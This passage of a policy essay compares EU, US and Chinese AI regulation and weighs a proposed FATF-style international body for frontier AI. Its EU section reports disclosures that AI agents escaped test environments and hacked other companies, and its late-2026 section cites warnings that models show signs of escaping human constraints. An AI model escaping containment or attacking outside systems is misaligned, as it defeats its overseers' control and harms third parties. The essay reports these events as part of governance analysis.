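They acknowledge that their table of high-risk uses comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal. The EU did not formally adopt the AI Act until 2024.

The criticism about more powerful AI is now the most out of date. Since August 2025, the final law has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers partly overlap with the roadmap's licensing plan, although the EU law doesn't require a company to have a licence to begin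 research.

That difference may soon matter. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies, and the EU's AI Office began looking into it. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers argue the law's exemption for research covers such testing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December. If the lawyers are right, the EU can act on a model once a company puts it on the market, but not on an accident during development. A licensing system would already apply at that stage.

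The criticism about facial recognition is partly out of date. The law bans most real-time biometric surveillance in public places, but the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse notes that it still allows some under broad national-security exceptions. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse also objects to how the law treats AI in migration and asylum cases. The criticism about labour and climate is the least outdated, because the law still focuses on the risks of AI systems in use.

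The EU has postponed the part of the AI Act that the roadmap praised. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and added prohibited practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It also moved the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products to 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* confirms that the risk-based approach remains.

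The roadmap said the EU's strategy regulated uses of AI and left the underlying technology "fundamentally unregulated". Enforcement is currently closer to the reverse, because the Commission can already penalise developers of general-purpose models, while the high-risk rules will not apply to uses such as an employer's CV-ranking software until December 2027.

### The United States

The American part of the comparison has changed the most. The roadmap based it on Biden's order, which relied on existing agencies and combined safety, innovation and competition with commitments to rights and equity. The order's main priorities were national security and economic competitiveness. Allen and colleagues approved of much of it but thought it neglected threats to democracy.

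President Donald Trump rescinded the order within days of taking office in January 2025. According to Risse, its replacement, Executive Order 14179, removed the safety reporting requirements and made the government responsible for enabling AI development. The registration scheme that was meant to be the basis for the roadmap's licences therefore ended that month.

The dispute has since moved to the states, nearly 40 of which pursued AI legislation in 2025. California now requires large AI developers to reduce risks from their models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. These details come from the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a comparison of the three powers up to early 2026.

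In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. It also discouraged Congress from creating a new federal AI regulator, the central institution in the roadmap's domestic plan. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by that spring.

As the roadmap describes, the United States still relies on existing agencies and sector laws, such as those on credit reporting and health data, and gives competitiveness a high priority. But the order that replaced Biden's does not include the federal commitments to safety testing and equity that set his apart.

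### China

For China, Allen and colleagues focused on the government's 2023 interim measures for generative AI, which require services to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid them to produce content that subverts state power or damages the national image. The government had softened an earlier draft that would have made companies responsible for whatever their systems produced. China had already required labels on synthetic content.

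China has added many rules since then, and describing its approach mainly as content control would now be too narrow. According to the University of Turku, an amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI into national legislation for the first time and called for stronger risk assessment. Rules from September 2025 require visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. In April 2026, ten government departments issued trial guidance that requires organisations working on AI to set up ethics committees and sends some high-risk projects to outside experts.

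China has no unified national AI law, but its state planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up work on basic, comprehensive AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) had reported a similar intention in July.

The roadmap overstates China's neglect of rights. Allen and colleagues write that China gives "no attention to the protection of rights", yet they quote the 2023 measures as protecting "the legitimate rights and interests of citizens". Such promises may mean little in practice, but in the same passage they credit China with an interest in blocking ethnic hatred "at least in the letter of the law", so they should count the written promise of rights too.

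According to Risse, China's data law resembles Europe's on paper and gives citizens some protection against companies, but it preserves the state's access to their data without meaningful independent oversight. Rights give way when they conflict with Communist Party control. Risse's main example is Xinjiang, where the authorities have used facial recognition and predictive policing to monitor and detain Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. The roadmap is right that Chinese law doesn't protect people from the state, but wrong to imply that it ignores their rights altogether.

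## How would a Financial Action Task Force for AI work, and does the comparison hold?

Wagman's proposed body would agree on standards for AI, check whether governments and companies meet them, and impose consequences on those that don't. The FATF is a good model for getting many governments to pass similar laws without a treaty, but a weaker one for making those laws work. The FATF has also never had to restrain a great power.

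### Three versions of the proposal

The FATF first appears in two sentences of the 2024 roadmap. Allen and colleagues called it "a potential model" for a task force that would lead AI policy and make sure countries and companies carried it out. They also proposed an "IAEA for AI" to deal with weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to bombs. Members of the AI version would pledge not to be the first to use AI weapons against another country's civilians or critical infrastructure, and would keep control over AI within their own borders. Allen and colleagues didn't explain how anyone would verify the pledge or how the two bodies would divide the work.

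*Weaponized AI*, which Harvard Kennedy School (2025) dates to 8 April 2025, drops the nuclear model. In it, Wagman lists what an AI version of the FATF would need: baseline standards for safe development, adoption of those standards in national policy, audits by independent experts, the same duties for companies everywhere, and regular reporting backed by enforcement. Equal duties would prevent companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest (regulatory arbitrage).

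In her Fortune article of May 2026, Wagman changed both the membership and the main danger:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | IAEA and FATF | FATF | FATF, with the nuclear comparison rejected |
| Who leads | Not specified | Western countries | The United States and China, plus a coalition such as the G20 |
| Main danger | AI weapons and unregulated open models | Criminals, terrorists and hostile states | Competition between developers of increasingly powerful AI |
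| Enforcement | Not specified | Reporting and unspecified enforcement | Access to markets, and rising costs for non-compliance |

Wagman doesn't explain why the membership changes, but it makes sense because the danger changes too. Western governments can work together against fraud without China's consent, but they need it to end a race with Chinese developers.

The nuclear comparison became popular in spring 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an IAEA for superintelligence (Klein and Patrick, 2024). Wagman now calls the comparison the wrong analogy. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and verifiable tests, she writes, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Bayer (2025) makes a similar point about decentralised, fast-moving development but still considers the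 comparison "partially valid".

Bayer's version is more accurate. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which inspectors could find, and the IAEA already inspects civilian plants as well as government ones. The comparison fails once the model is trained, because it is then a file that people can copy. Wagman also relies on the nuclear example when she cites proliferation as a danger that countries have united to contain.

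### Why restraint needs outside rules

Wagman wrote the Fortune article days after Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical calling for the regulation of AI. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, stood beside the Pope and acknowledged that AI companies' incentives can conflict with doing the right thing. Wagman describes the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI as "serious efforts", but each company sets its own thresholds and decides how much to disclose. She argues that a company that slows down while its rivals don't "has simply lost ground", and that a government that restrains only its own companies has the same problem.

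A simple game with invented numbers illustrates her argument. Two companies each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 although both would prefer 3. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make holding back the better choice for both.

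But the penalty has to grow with the gain from racing. If racing alone were worth 10 points, the penalty would have to exceed 7, and be higher still if offenders often escaped detection. A country usually gives up little by tightening its banking rules, so the threat of grey-listing can be enough. A government that expects AI to determine its military position might accept a much heavier penalty.

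### From a norm to a penalty

Wagman would start with broad norms for risks that countries already agree on. Governments would turn these into criteria based on real-world outcomes, because she expects detailed technical rules to go out of date within months. Panels of public- and private-sector experts would judge compliance, and the results would affect access to markets.

She doesn't work through an example. Independent testing before release is one norm that would fit her design, and it might work like this:

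1. Governments agree that no company should release a frontier model until outsiders have tested whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.
2. They define a result instead of a testing method. For instance, specialists with a month's access must fail to get useful help from the version that the company plans to release.
3. A panel examines the evidence and checks whether the company's home regulator would have stopped a model that failed.
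4. A company that passes can sell the model in all member countries. One that skips the test loses access to those markets, and a country that tolerates this faces restrictions that increase over time.

Much of this is guesswork because Wagman doesn't say which models the rules would cover, who would appoint and pay the panels, or who would decide on penalties and hear appeals. The private-sector seats create a conflict of interest, since many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the company under review or one of its competitors. A test before release would also miss accidents during development, and the EU's rules may have the same gap.

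FATF evaluators judge countries and leave individual banks to national supervisors. Wagman's panels would judge companies as well, so governments would have to let foreign experts examine some of their most valuable firms.

### What the FATF has achieved

Wagman concedes that the FATF is "far from perfect" but says it "did change behaviour at scale". It certainly changed laws. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

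Changes in practice were much smaller. Of the 120 countries assessed, 97 per cent had low or moderate marks for preventing financial crime in the private sector, and only 10 per cent had effective supervision. About half had adequate laws on who owns companies and trusts, but only 9 per cent were substantially effective at applying them. The FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

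Outcome criteria alone would not solve this, because the FATF has been grading outcomes since 2013 and countries still received these grades. To put more pressure on countries to improve, the latest round of evaluations gives greater weight to results and sets deadlines for the main reforms, according to FATF (2026).

The best defence of Wagman's comparison is that frontier AI has far fewer companies to supervise than finance does. The FATF found that large international banks generally understood their risks and had better controls, while small financial firms, estate agents, lawyers and accountants did badly. The handful of companies that build frontier models are more like the large banks. This defence doesn't extend to the fraud described in Wagman's earlier articles, which involves huge numbers of users and many cheaper models.

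The researcher Ronald Pol has criticised the whole system more harshly. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), he estimated that it affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and that compliance costs businesses more than a hundred times what authorities recover from criminals. But estimates of criminal income are rough, and money recovered is an incomplete measure of success because it leaves out any crime the rules deter.

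But defenders of the system can't show how much crime it deters. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, which includes banks and public authorities, acknowledges this. Its *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but reports that confiscation "stays small" and that the preventive effect is unmeasured. An AI body would find it even harder to show that it prevents harm, because a decade without an AI-assisted biological attack could mean that the rules worked or that nobody would have succeeded anyway.

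An AI body could also cause a version of banks' de-risking, which GCFFC links to legal uncertainty. A cloud company might refuse every researcher and start-up in a listed country because checking each one costs too much. An AI body could reduce this harm by exempting low-risk uses from the start. According to NGM's *About the FATF*, the FATF changed its standards in 2025, more than three decades after it was founded, to encourage proportionate controls and financial inclusion.

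### The cryptocurrency standard

Cryptocurrency is Wagman's best evidence that the FATF's method can work for a new technology controlled by private companies. She says she helped shape "the crypto framework now adopted by more than 120 countries". The FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency firms in October 2018 and added detailed requirements in June 2019. Countries must license, register or ban the firms. Under the "Travel Rule", firms must pass on identifying information about the sender and recipient of a transfer.

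The figures in the July 2026 update, FATF (2026), are less impressive. The first three rows below come from countries' own survey answers, which the FATF did not verify. The last two come from the FATF's published evaluations and follow-up reports.

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Report having assessed the risks | 124 of 145 |
| Report requiring a licence or registration | 95 of 130 |
| Report having licensed or registered a firm | 76 of 130 |
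| Rated compliant or largely compliant | 52 of 149 |
| Rated fully compliant | 1 of 149 |

Wagman gives no source for "more than 120". The closest match is the 124 countries that say they have assessed the risks, which is only a first step towards adopting the framework. Evaluators found that just 48 of 149 countries met or mostly met the requirement for that step.

The share of countries rated compliant or largely compliant with the standard is still rising, from 30 per cent in 2025 to 35 per cent in 2026. In the survey, 83 per cent of respondents said they had passed Travel Rule laws, though almost half of the countries with such laws had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under them. The FATF has therefore persuaded many governments to regulate a technology they might otherwise have left alone. But it extended its standards nine years after Bitcoin's launch, and almost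 eight years later most countries still fall well short, a pace that would be much too slow for frontier AI.

### Where AI differs from banking

A FATF listing hurts a country because its banks depend on other banks, especially for access to US dollars. AI has no equivalent dependence. The nearest substitutes are advanced chips, cloud computing and sales in large markets, which a coalition could withhold from most countries. The coalition would have less power over China, which has a huge home market and makes some of its own chips, and over the United States, whose companies dominate the supply of chips and cloud services.

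Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the coalition's leverage further. The FATF's cryptocurrency standard has a similar gap. It covers decentralised finance (financial services that run largely on software) only where a person or company has control. Of 142 countries, 44 said their safeguards covered decentralised finance, but only two had licensed or registered such a service.

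Wagman doesn't discuss open models in the 2026 article. The best available way to govern them is to regulate developers before they release a model, while someone still controls it. The roadmap's proposed ban on "unregulated release to open source" would do that. But every country with a capable developer would have to join, because a single release can spread copies worldwide.

Timing is another problem. The FATF and its regional partners began a round of evaluations in 2013 and had finished 120 of 205 jurisdictions by the end of 2021. The FATF has since shortened the cycle, but it is still slow compared with AI companies, which release new models every few months. The reports on Canada and Türkiye that the FATF adopted in June 2026, for example, were not due out until September or October, after a further quality review. Wagman responds that criteria based on outcomes will last longer than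 technical rules. Those criteria may last, but each new model would still need a new test. An AI body would do better to supervise the leading companies continuously and review countries' laws less often.

The FATF has also been lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States a low mark for preventing the misuse of companies, but the FATF did not list it. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership over the war in Ukraine but did not put the country on the black list. Wagman deals with this by calling a US-China understanding "essential" and proposing a broader coalition to add pressure. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part to the two governments. Each would want proof that the other was keeping its promises, the kind of proof that nuclear inspectors are meant to provide.

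### Other designs

Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute also draws on the FATF. The G7 countries published a code of conduct for advanced AI in October 2023 as part of their Hiroshima AI Process. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar hopes the process can expand as the FATF did, from a G7 project to a body that includes China. National AI safety institutes would do the shared technical work, much as financial intelligence units do on money laundering.

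Shankar is more cautious than Wagman about penalties. Governments might restrict a risky country's access to advanced AI or cloud computing, but G7 members would first have to agree on much more of their AI and data policy. Starting with the G7 would be easier than starting with a US-China deal, though it would do little in the meantime about the race between the US and China.

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues make a more specific proposal about market access in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries' regulation of AI instead of certifying companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. These restrictions would give governments a strong reason to join, but the import ban would be hard to enforce because a customs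 officer can't tell by looking at a car part whether its designer used a model from an uncertified country.

Klein and Patrick favour a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions that each handle part of the work. A Microsoft volume similarly treats the FATF as one of several possible models, alongside bodies for aviation, nuclear energy, particle physics and climate science. Under a regime complex, countries could start on the easier tasks without waiting for agreement on a single powerful organisation. The risk is that governments and companies will favour whichever body has the weakest requirements. Wagman's panels could be part of such a system, but they would need enough authority to prevent this.

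### Events in late 2026

Anthropic has since shown that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Their estimate supports Wagman's view that restraint by one company achieves little.

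OpenAI's leaders came closer to her proposal. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They proposed measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Wagman's criteria would face the same difficulty, because even companies that want common limits disagree about what to measure.

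The laboratories have made more progress on outside review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to its employees', and compared the evaluators to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These arrangements make continuous supervision look practical, and they are much faster than a FATF evaluation. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators have access only because the companies agreed to it.

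Support from governments is less certain. President Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). A deal that also bound China might meet that condition. But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). In China, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The two countries may share enough concern to begin talks, but letting foreign experts into their laboratories would be a far bigger step.

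The United Nations offers a broader forum. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) urged the organisers of the first Global Dialogue, scheduled for July, not to let it become two days of scripted national statements. In September, Finlay (2026) wrote in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks "is already in our hands". The second Global Dialogue is due in May 2027, when Anthropic will have been training its next model for about four months if it keeps to Amodei's timetable.
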